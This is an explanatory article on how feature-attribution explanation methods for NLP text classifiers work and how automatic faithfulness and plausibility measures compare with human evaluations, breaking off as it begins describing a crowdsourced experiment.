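# Do the best explanation methods for NLP models change once human judgement and prior knowledge are taken into account?

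## What is an explanation method for a language model, and what could "best" mean?

An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. In natural language processing (NLP), which deals with software that handles human language, the method usually scores each word of the input for its influence on the model's prediction, and a display shades the highest-scoring words. Researchers call this feature attribution, or saliency. They have proposed dozens of attribution methods over the past decade, and they usually rank them with automatic measures that involve no human reader.

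People who read explanations may do better with a different method from the one that scores highest on an automatic measure. They also bring expectations about the right answer to any test, and on some tests they can score well by following those expectations and ignoring the explanation. Whether the same methods still rank highest once an experiment accounts for both facts depends on how the methods work and on what "best" means.

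### A classifier and its mistakes

Most of the relevant experiments concern text classifiers. A text classifier assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, and predicts the label with the highest probability. Developers build many classifiers from a language model, a neural network trained to fill in or continue text, by adding a final layer and training the model further on labelled examples. Datasets record the correct label for each text, called the gold label. A model error is a prediction that differs from the gold label.

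*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) gives a real example of an explanation. A film review opens "steve martin is one of the funniest men alive" and says Martin can be hilarious, but warns that this film has none of that humour. The gold label is negative, but a small neural network predicted positive. An attribution method marked "funniest" and "hilarious" as supporting the prediction and "disappointment" as one of the strongest words against it. The network labelled 83.2% of film reviews correctly, so about one prediction in six was wrong. An explanation concerns the model's prediction, whatever the gold label is, so a good explanation for this review helps a reader see how the model went wrong.

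### How the methods score words

The simplest method, word omission, deletes a word and records the change in the prediction. Write $x$ for the text, $\hat{y}$ for the predicted label and $x_{\setminus w}$ for the text without the word $w$:

$$\text{score}(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\setminus w})$$

A positive score means that the word supported the prediction, a negative score that it counted against it. Suppose a classifier gives "not a bad film" a probability of 0.80 of being positive. With invented probabilities for the shortened texts, the working looks like this:

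| Word deleted | Text left | Probability of "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | a bad film | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| a | not bad film | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| bad | not a film | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| film | not a bad | 0.74 | 0.06 |

Deleting "bad" leaves "not a film", so "bad" gets the second-highest score in support of a positive prediction, although many readers would expect it to count against one. The four scores also add up to 1.23, more than the whole probability being explained, because "not" and "bad" work together and each gets credit for their joint effect. Omission can also give words too little credit. If "funniest" and "hilarious" would each be enough for a positive prediction, deleting either one changes little, so both score near zero. As Nguyen notes, omission estimates each word's contribution independently, and it takes a lot of computation because the model must run again for every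 word.

Another version of the idea, *occlusion*, replaces the word with a neutral token instead of deleting it. It is one of five methods in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), so these techniques are still in use. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) measured the change in the model's support for the correct label, not the predicted one. In the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", the word "skip" scored −0.83, meaning that the model supported the correct label more strongly without it. Using the correct label helps to find what confused a model, but it requires someone to know the correct answer.

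Gradient methods replace deletion with calculus. A neural network converts each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a derivative gives the rate at which the model's score would change if those numbers moved slightly. With $F$ for the model's score for a label and $e_i$ for the embedding of word $i$, the vanilla gradient method uses the size of that derivative:

$$s_i = \left| \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i} \right|$$

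Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) adapted this method from image recognition in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. The derivative has one entry for each number in the embedding (60 in their models), so getting one score per word also requires combining the entries, for instance by averaging them. The method takes little compute, but it treats the model as linear near the input, and they found a case where that misleads. A simple recurrent network correctly labelled "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, yet only the second clause got high gradient scores. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so the scores cannot separate evidence for a label from evidence against it.

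Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies the derivative by the embedding itself, $s_i = e_i \cdot \partial F / \partial e_i$. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, compare it with the gradient alone using a model that predicts capital in ten years as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. An investor puts \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment. Gradient times input gives \$105,000 and \$10,000, the amounts the two investments contribute to the predicted capital. The two methods rank the investments in opposite orders, but each ranking is correct for what it measures.

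Both scores break down where the model's output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for a change that it produced alone. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a baseline input $x'$ to stand for the absence of information and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

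$$\mathrm{IG}_k(x) = (x_k - x'_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha$$

Here $k$ picks out a single number in the embeddings, and a word's score is the sum over its numbers. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. This holds generally and goes by the name of completeness:

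$$\sum_k \mathrm{IG}_k(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

If the classifier gives "not a bad film" 0.80 and the baseline 0.50, the word scores must total 0.30, the difference between the two. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps and checks the total against this difference.

Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from a list of such desirable properties because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults of the model, faults of the method and side effects of altering the input. Counterexamples were later found to their proof that only integrated gradients has all these properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of properties that only integrated gradients satisfies. These results still leave the choice of baseline open. For text, Sundararajan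 and colleagues recommend embeddings of all zeros, which correspond to no actual text. The choice of baseline can change how much credit each input gets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets ½, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1.

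DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, but it does so in one backward pass. At each unit of the network, it uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT gives the same scores as gradient times input if the baseline is zero, the network has no additive bias terms, and its only nonlinear units are rectified linear ones, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative values to zero.

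LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no derivatives and works on any classifier:

1. Make many altered copies of the text by deleting random sets of words.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability $f(z)$.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls.
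4. Fit a linear model $g$ that predicts the probability from which words are present, making $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$ as small as possible with a limited number of words. Here $z'$ is the list of words present in copy $z$.

The coefficients of $g$ are the word scores. The invented example shows how much they can differ from the omission scores. If only "not" and "bad" can be removed, and the model gives "a film" a probability of 0.55, the four versions have probabilities of 0.80 (both words present), 0.10 ("not" missing), 0.35 ("bad" missing) and 0.55 (both missing). With equal weights, the best linear fit gives "not" a coefficient of 0.25 and "bad" a coefficient of zero, whereas omission gave them scores of 0.70 and 0.45. Putting more weight on the copies nearest the original brings the coefficients closer to the omission scores. SHAP, a related method, averages a word's contribution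 over the different orders in which the words could enter the text.

Attention weights come for free. Many language models contain attention mechanisms, which compute a relevance number $u_i$ for each word and turn these into weights that sum to one:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k)}$$

The model uses attention weights to average its internal representations of the words. These weights resemble importance scores, but they don't show whether a word counts for or against a label, and they stay the same whichever label one wants to explain. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient scores and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on how one defines explanation, and that the alternative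 weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that this debate mostly concerned small classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have many attention mechanisms in each of many layers, so anyone using the weights as an explanation has to choose how to average them. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

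### How much the methods disagree

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, applied seven explanation methods to 100 film reviews before testing the methods on people. They took the 40 highest-scoring words from each method and calculated the percentage that each pair of methods had in common.

| | Attention, all layers | Attention, last layer | Vanilla gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
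|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 50.4 | | | | | |
| Vanilla gradient | 57.5 | 48.5 | | | | |
| Gradient × input | 31.2 | 32.0 | 37.7 | | | |
| Integrated gradients | 34.8 | 33.9 | 40.3 | 37.0 | | |
| DeepLIFT | 31.8 | 32.0 | 37.9 | 87.2 | 37.5 | |
| LIME | 28.7 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 28.3 |

LIME and integrated gradients share 29.7% of their picks, or about 12 words of 40. Two random picks of 40 from a text of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the longest the study allowed, would share about 16%, and more in a shorter text. Gradient times input and DeepLIFT share 87.2%, so an evaluation that includes both nearly counts one method twice. The equivalence that Ancona and colleagues proved probably explains much of that overlap, although BERT, the language model behind the classifier, does not exactly meet the conditions of the proof.

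Agreement also depends on how many of the top-ranked words are compared. On emotion classification, *PLEX* (2025) compared a newer method with LIME and found that the two methods ranked the same word first nearly 80% of the time, but the overlap was 55% for the top two words and around 50% for the top three. Of the practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work.

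Such conflicts can arise even without bugs. Ancona and colleagues showed that occlusion and the main gradient-based methods all account correctly for the removal of any set of inputs only when the model behaves linearly, in which case they give the same result. A single number per word cannot represent an interaction like that between "not" and "bad", so each method divides the joint effect by some convention. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. That seems right when the explanation has no stated purpose, but one method can serve a given purpose better than another.

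### Three meanings of "best"

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how well it matches the reasons a person would find convincing. An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of unseen messages correctly, but LIME showed it relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. An explanation that marks "Posting" is faithful but implausible, because the word has nothing to do with atheism. If the explanation marked "God" instead, it would look sensible but hide the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words.

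Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with a human rationale, the words an annotator marked as evidence for the gold label. For the Steve Martin review, a rationale would surely include "disappointment", which counted against the model's prediction. A faithful explanation of that error would therefore score poorly on plausibility.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a 2020 opinion paper, argues that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The paper also rules out gold labels, because a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. It recommends treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

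Simulatability is how well a person, or a stand-in for one, can predict the model's output with the help of explanations. The usual test is forward prediction, in which participants see an input and its explanation and guess what the model said, "regardless of the true output", as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, put it. For $N$ items, with $g_i$ the guess and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction, the score is the share of matches:

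$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,g_i = \hat{y}_i\,]$$

The benefit of an explanation is the difference between this score with and without it. For the Steve Martin review, the right guess is "positive".

An explanation can help its users without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* imagines a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, though the highlights would not reflect its reasoning. People can also misread a faithful explanation. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) found that a word's length affected how important people thought it was to the model, even though the shading showed its importance directly. The paper also points to belief bias, the tendency to judge by what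 already seems believable.

### Three ways to test

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how much human involvement they require. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no participants, only a formal measure that stands in for explanation quality, such as an automatic faithfulness score or a comparison with rationales that annotators marked earlier. Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation, or saying what would have to change in an input to alter the output. Application-grounded evaluation takes place in the real setting, for example with doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether the work improves. The natural baseline is how much explanations written by other people would have helped.

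Evaluation becomes much more expensive as it moves from formal measures to the real setting, but it also gives stronger evidence to anyone who wants to use a method there. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal measures, which involve no participants, most appropriate once human experiments have validated them. A year later, Nguyen wrote that researchers often used word-deletion scores because they are fast and easy to reproduce, but knew of no work that had analysed how these scores compare with human evaluation.

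## Which methods win on measures that need no users?

Researchers have two main ways to score an explanation without showing it to anyone. They can delete the highlighted words and see what happens to the prediction, which aims to measure faithfulness. They can also compare the highlighted words with those human annotators marked earlier, which measures plausibility. A method that does well on one measure may do badly on the other.

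### Deleting the highlighted words

If the highlighted words drove a prediction, the model should lose confidence when someone deletes them, and it should stay confident when someone deletes everything else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these expectations into two scores that many later studies adopted. With $r$ for the highlighted words and $x_{\setminus r}$ for the text without them:

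$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\setminus r})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

The invented classifier gave "not a bad film" a probability of 0.80 of being positive. If an explanation highlights only "not", deleting it leaves "a bad film" at 0.10, so comprehensiveness is 0.70. If the explanation also highlights "bad", and the model gives "not bad" on its own a probability of 0.75, sufficiency is 0.05, which is very good. But deleting both words leaves "a film" at 0.55, so comprehensiveness falls to 0.25. The longer explanation is surely the better account of why the model called the text positive. Its comprehensiveness is lower because deleting only "not" makes the text negative, while deleting both words makes it neutral.

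When an explanation consists of one word, its comprehensiveness equals that word's omission score. Word omission therefore always picks the single word that scores best on this measure, and other methods that remove words, such as LIME, may also have an advantage.

Attribution methods score every word, so someone has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues sometimes used the average length of the human rationales in a dataset. To avoid depending on one cut-off, they also deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results. They call this the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

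$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \Big( p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\setminus r_k}) \Big)$$

Here $B$ is the set of five cut-offs, $r_k$ contains the tokens above cut-off $k$, and $r_0$ is empty. Suppose a model assigns its predicted label a probability of 0.90 on a 100-token review, and deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 tokens lowers it to 0.88, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45. The drops add up to 1.12. The untouched text counts as a sixth drop, of zero, so the average is 1.12 / 6, or 0.19. Sufficiency is averaged the same way. Nguyen's switching point, a related measure, is the share of words one must delete before the predicted label changes.

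### Texts unlike any the model was trained on

When a classifier trained on whole reviews is given one with half its words deleted, its confidence may drop because evidence is missing or just because the text is unlike its training data. The score from a deletion test mixes the two effects. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), lists this shift away from normal inputs among the limits of deletion tests, along with the removal of useful context.

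Models can also be too confident on strange inputs. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which models stayed confident after losing most of their input, even when the remaining words looked like nonsense to people. In an example from *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), confidence rises. The human rationale for a positive film review is "the greatest family-oriented", and the model gives those words alone a higher probability of being positive than the full text, so sufficiency is negative. The paper suggests that the other words are noise that steers the model away from the right label. The classifier could also be overreacting to an isolated superlative, and the sufficiency score can't distinguish between these explanations.

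The simplest reply to the objection is to compare each method with random deletion, which damages the text without targeting the evidence. In the film-review test of DeYoung and colleagues, the best method scored 0.187 on comprehensiveness. Random word orders scored 0.058, nearly a third as much, without using any information about the model. The margin over random is more informative than the raw score, but it doesn't fully correct for the damage, because one method may remove scattered adjectives and another whole phrases, which damages the text in different ways.

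Retraining is a more thorough remedy. A 2019 technique called ROAR trains a new model on the altered inputs for each fraction deleted, so the inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model. This takes far more computation and also changes what is measured. If the deleted word is "funniest", the new model can learn to rely on "hilarious", even if the old model ignored it. The result then reflects how much information the texts still contain rather than what the original model used.

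Other researchers make the deletion less disruptive, many by putting a neutral token in the word's place. BERT was originally trained to fill in masked words, but not in texts made up mostly of masks. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, replaced words with padding tokens and report that deleting the words gave similar results for BERT. Sun describes further refinements, including one that alters each token's numerical representation to make the input less unnatural, and a rescaling of the AOPC that lets researchers compare scores across models and texts.

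None of this fully separates the effect of losing evidence from the effect of damaging the text. The objection applies most to absolute scores. Damaged text is a less likely explanation for a large gap between two methods on the same model and the same texts, provided the gap remains when the words are removed in a different way. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by planting a shortcut in the training data, so that they know in advance which word the model relies on.

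### Matching the words that people mark

DeYoung and colleagues combined seven existing datasets with human rationales into a benchmark called ERASER. The texts range from film reviews to articles on clinical trials, and their average length varies across datasets from 16 to 4,761 tokens.

For methods that select words outright, the benchmark measures overlap with the words an annotator marked. If the annotator marks five neighbouring words and the explanation highlights the last four plus the next two, the selections share four of the seven words they cover, so their intersection over union is 4/7, or 0.57. Anything above 0.5 counts as a match. A finer measure compares individual tokens. Precision is the share of highlighted words that the annotator also marked, here 4/6, and recall is the share of marked words that the explanation also highlighted, here 4/5. Their harmonic mean, the F1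 score, is 0.73.

For methods that give every word a graded score, the benchmark calculates precision and recall as it lowers a threshold through the scores, then takes the area under the resulting curve (AUPRC). If an annotator marked two words and a method ranks them first and third, precision is 1 at the first marked word and 2/3 at the second. Averaging these values, a common way to calculate the area, gives 0.83.

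These scores measure plausibility, and they can penalise faithful explanations. The atheism classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied on words that no sensible annotator would mark, so a faithful explanation that highlighted only "Posting", "Host" and "Re" would score zero. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* mentions a similar weakness in argument classifiers, which tend to rely on the vocabulary of particular topics. The paper treats human rationales as a way to expose this kind of reliance. That is a good use for them, but it works only if the explanation method is already faithful, because otherwise a low score could be due to either the model or the method.

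Model errors also complicate the comparison with human rationales, because the rationales support the gold label. Atanasova and colleagues therefore computed each explanation for the gold label, whatever the model had predicted. This makes the comparison fair, but when the model is wrong, the score reflects the evidence for a label it did not predict.

The film-review results of DeYoung and colleagues show how far apart the two kinds of measure can be. They added a recurrent network with an attention mechanism on top of BERT and compared three ways of scoring the words:

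| Method | Agreement with human rationales (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Simple gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

On film reviews, attention came first on agreement with the annotators and last of the three methods on comprehensiveness. LIME led both deletion measures but agreed with the annotators hardly more than random scores did. LIME also led both deletion measures on the other four datasets where the classifier used BERT. Attention led on agreement on three of the five datasets and LIME on two, so the best method often, but not always, changed with the measure. On a set of commonsense questions, random scores (0.594) matched the human rationales better than LIME did (0.544).

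### Gradient methods lead in 2020

Atanasova and colleagues then ran a much broader comparison. They trained a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of words, an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, and BERT. They used three datasets. The first contains film reviews averaging 835 tokens each, and the second contains tweets labelled by sentiment, averaging about 20. In the third, e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained five copies of each network on each dataset and averaged the results.

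The methods included three based on gradients: the vanilla gradient, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation, which passes only non-negative gradients back through certain units. The other three were occlusion, LIME and a sampling version of Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP. To test faithfulness, the team masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how well the model still classified. A smaller area under this curve means that performance collapsed sooner, so lower is better. For agreement with human rationales they used average precision, where higher is better. These are the main results for BERT:

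| Method | Agreement: e-SNLI | Agreement: reviews | Agreement: tweets | Faithfulness: e-SNLI | Faithfulness: reviews | Faithfulness: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (L2 norm) | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Vanilla gradient (L2 norm) | 0.615 | 0.188 | 0.726 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
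| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Gradient × input (mean) | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

Gradient times input had the highest agreement on every dataset and the highest faithfulness on the two datasets of short texts. On film reviews, no method beat random scores on faithfulness by more than a fraction of a point, and occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling did clearly worse than random. The gradient methods' results on film reviews also varied by about nine points between the five copies of the model. Nguyen and Lu and colleagues also used film reviews, so this weakness is relevant to some of the human studies.

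An agreement score of 0.6 would be poor on tweets but very high on film reviews, because random scores reach 0.573 on tweets and only 0.079 on reviews. This difference arises mainly because annotators marked about half the words of a tweet but only about 7% of a review.

The table also lists gradient times input twice, with two ways of combining the hundreds of numbers that the method computes for each word. The L2 norm squares the numbers, adds them up and takes the square root, which discards their signs. The mean keeps the signs, so positive and negative numbers can cancel. On e-SNLI, gradient times input was the best method with the L2 norm and slightly worse than random with the mean. Many users would leave this choice to the software, but it made more difference than the choice between gradient methods. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences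 between words. Cancellation probably matters too, since the vanilla gradient, which normally takes absolute values first, gave nearly identical results with the L2 norm and the mean.

The study measured three further properties. The first was how well the word scores indicate the model's confidence. Methods based on removing words did best on this measure. Atanasova and colleagues had expected this, because those methods compute their scores from changes in confidence. The second was whether models with similar internal activations get similar explanations for the same text, and the third was whether texts that a single model processes similarly get similar explanations. Averaged over all five properties, a gradient method came first in seven of the nine combinations of network and dataset, and LIME came first in the other two. Gradient methods also needed far less computation. For BERT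 on film reviews, Shapley sampling took about 4,500 times as much computation as the vanilla gradient.

An average like this gives every property equal weight, which a user who cares only about faithfulness has no reason to do. A more serious obstacle to naming a general winner is that studies disagree even on the same dataset. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues found LIME far ahead of the gradient, with a comprehensiveness of 0.437 against 0.180, but Atanasova and colleagues found the gradient well ahead of LIME. DeYoung and colleagues measured falls in probability and stopped after deleting half the tokens, while Atanasova and colleagues measured classification performance and masked tokens until none were left. The studies also used different classifiers and different ways of removing words. Any of these choices could have produced the reversal, and so could different settings for LIME.

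### Shapley values and LIME lead in 2024

Lu and Ma tested whether a method must give up some faithfulness to become more plausible, as many researchers assume. They used classifiers built from BERT and its relative RoBERTa on short film-review sentences, voice-assistant commands and newsgroup posts. They compared gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values, LIME and two attention methods.

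Shapley values were the most faithful on the film and newsgroup texts, and shared the lead with LIME on the voice commands. The gaps were large. For BERT on newsgroup posts, comprehensiveness was 0.887 for Shapley values, 0.688 for LIME, 0.435 for attention weights, 0.268 for gradient times input and 0.216 for integrated gradients. This nearly reverses the 2020 result, in which Shapley sampling was no better than random for BERT on e-SNLI. Text length may be part of the reason. Most of the film sentences and commands had fewer than ten words, and a seven-word text has only 128 subsets of words, so estimating its Shapley values well takes little computation. For a review of 835 tokens, sampling can cover only a tiny fraction of the subsets.

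To measure plausibility, Lu and Ma used word rankings from GPT-4 in place of human rankings. They first compared GPT-4's rankings with those of one NLP researcher on some of the texts and found rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.86. Shapley values and LIME shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on the film sentences and voice commands. Lu and Ma conclude that explanations can be both faithful and plausible.

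The evidence for the plausibility half of that conclusion is thin. The texts averaged seven to nine words, so choosing four words at random would already give an overlap of about half. Over the full ranking of words, all methods correlated weakly with GPT-4. One researcher is also weak support for calling the rankings human.

More surprisingly, GPT-4's own word rankings beat every gradient and attention method for BERT on newsgroup posts, with a comprehensiveness of 0.585, even though GPT-4 had access only to the text and the label, not to the classifiers. When a classifier is accurate and the texts are simple, a sensible guess about which words matter will often be right about the model too. A high deletion score therefore doesn't prove that a method uses the model's internals. Such texts are also a poor test of whether faithfulness and plausibility conflict, because the conflict should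 appear where the model relies on something that a sensible reader would not expect.

### The newest comparisons

Sun's thesis, submitted in July 2026, includes work first published in 2025 that compares scores for single tokens with scores for pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases, one from each part of the input. In fact-checking, a model has to relate a claim to a piece of evidence, and scores for single tokens cannot show which parts of the two it matched. Sun tested versions of each form based on Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients. With two datasets and two models (BERT and BART, a related model that can also generate text), this made twelve comparisons. Because phrases contain more words, Sun adjusted the cut-offs so that every form removed the same number of tokens, then counted how often the predicted label changed.

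Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the twelve comparisons, and token pairs in the other five. Phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven of the twelve. Phrase pairs and token pairs also matched the human annotations better. On this measure, single tokens did worse than a random selection in ten of the twelve cases. Sun sees a trade-off, because the form that people find most natural includes connecting words that help a reader make sense of it but contribute little to the prediction. Phrase pairs also did best in most tests with a second model trained to imitate the first.

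Among the single-token methods, attention scored highest on comprehensiveness for BERT, and Shapley values scored highest for BART. Attention had scored lowest of the three methods on this measure in the tests by DeYoung and colleagues, which again shows that a method's ranking in one setting is a poor guide to its ranking in another.

Another chapter of the thesis tests explanations against a known answer. Sun gave language models a question and a document that contradicted what they had learned in training. If a model gave the document's answer, it must have used the document, and a good explanation should highlight the relevant words there. When Sun gave a model two conflicting documents, its answer showed which one it had used. Across five models and four datasets, a new method called MechLight, which builds its highlights from particular attention heads, did best in most cases. Gradient-based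 methods were of little use. All four methods got worse as the documents grew longer, and all were biased towards certain positions in the input. The methods that won in 2020 fail this test, which is probably the more relevant one for users of current chat systems, since those systems often answer from retrieved documents.

Generative language models offer a new kind of explanation, the extractive self-explanation, in which the model names the words that supposedly led to its answer. *Mind the Gap* examined these in three classification tasks, with models of between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' reasoning. This is to be expected, because a model trained on human text can produce the reasons a person would give whether or not those reasons affected its answer.

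*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) looked at another kind of explanation, in which the model edits the text in a way that should change its own decision. Feeding the edited text back to the model shows whether the decision changes. Larger models produced more faithful edits, and their edits also increasingly targeted the words in human rationales, so faithfulness and plausibility improved together. But changing only the prompt, so that it used rationales to guide the model, made the same model's edits smaller and more human-looking while changing its decision less reliably.

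### What the annotators marked, and why

Agreement scores use human rationales as a fixed standard. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much these rationales vary by collecting new ones for 100 film-review sentences and 100 commonsense questions. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, annotated each text under each set of instructions.

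Annotation quality was a problem from the start. The instructions required workers to mark at least one word, but among workers with approval rates above 80%, about 17% of the annotations for the commonsense questions were empty. Raising the threshold to 95% cut this to 1.7%. Even then, some workers marked only the first word of each text, or words like "the" and "is". The platform's certificate for reliable workers did not solve the problem either, so Chiang and Lee selected good annotators by hand for the rest of the study.

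They then varied the instructions. Whether workers were asked for words that "support" the label or words that are "critical for predicting" it made no clear difference. Workers who saw sample annotations with complete phrases marked considerably more words than those who saw samples with only the few words a reader could not do without. The shortest rationales came from a precise instruction to mark a word if removing it would lower the worker's confidence in the label.

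Such differences directly affect the scores. If a review calls a film "a psychological masterpiece", one annotator might mark only "masterpiece" and another the whole phrase. An explanation that highlights "masterpiece" gets an F1 score of 1 against the first rationale and 0.5 against the second. Chiang and Lee found that some explanation methods score better against rationales from particular instructions. The instruction about removing words nearly describes occlusion, so it could easily favour methods of that type.

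Published benchmarks rarely give enough detail to correct for this. Chiang and Lee found that only three of the seven datasets in the benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues included information about who annotated the test texts, and those three did not specify the instructions. Where the rules are known, they can be restrictive. For e-SNLI pairs in which the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, annotators could mark words only in the second. If a model bases such a prediction partly on the first sentence, a faithful explanation will lose points because of this rule.

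Human rationales with good sufficiency scores may not be useful to models either. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* added human rationales to a classifier's training and found that their sufficiency scores did not predict an improvement.

### Is there an automatic winner?

No method is clearly the best across automatic measures. LIME did best on deletion tests in 2019, gradient methods in 2020 and Shapley values in 2024, and each result held for particular models, text lengths and ways of removing words. Different methods do best on agreement with human rationales, but that agreement would be the wrong basis for choosing a faithful method even if all annotators followed the same instructions.

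For short texts, Shapley values and LIME are strong candidates if computing time doesn't matter, and gradients combined with the L2 norm are a fast alternative. For long texts, anyone choosing a method should first check that it beats random scores on their own model. Automatic measures produce many different rankings, so there is no single one for a study with human participants to overturn. A fair comparison requires calculating the automatic scores on the same model and texts that the participants see.

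## Do people who use the explanations rank them as automatic measures do?

Human results mostly agree with deletion tests when LIME is left out, but including it weakens the agreement considerably. In a large experiment by Lu and colleagues, people did slightly worse with the words LIME picked than with words picked at random, although LIME leads the published deletion tests on similar reviews. There is good reason to suspect that LIME's poor result came from its settings.

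### Guessing the class from a few words

Lu and colleagues recruited 800 workers on Lancers, a Japanese platform for small online tasks. They trained BERT classifiers to label film reviews as positive or negative, and news items as world, sports, business or science. For the main experiment, they picked 100 texts from each dataset that the classifier had labelled correctly. They ran seven attribution methods on every text, plus a baseline that scored words at random, and kept the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 highest-scoring words. This made 4,000 displays per dataset.

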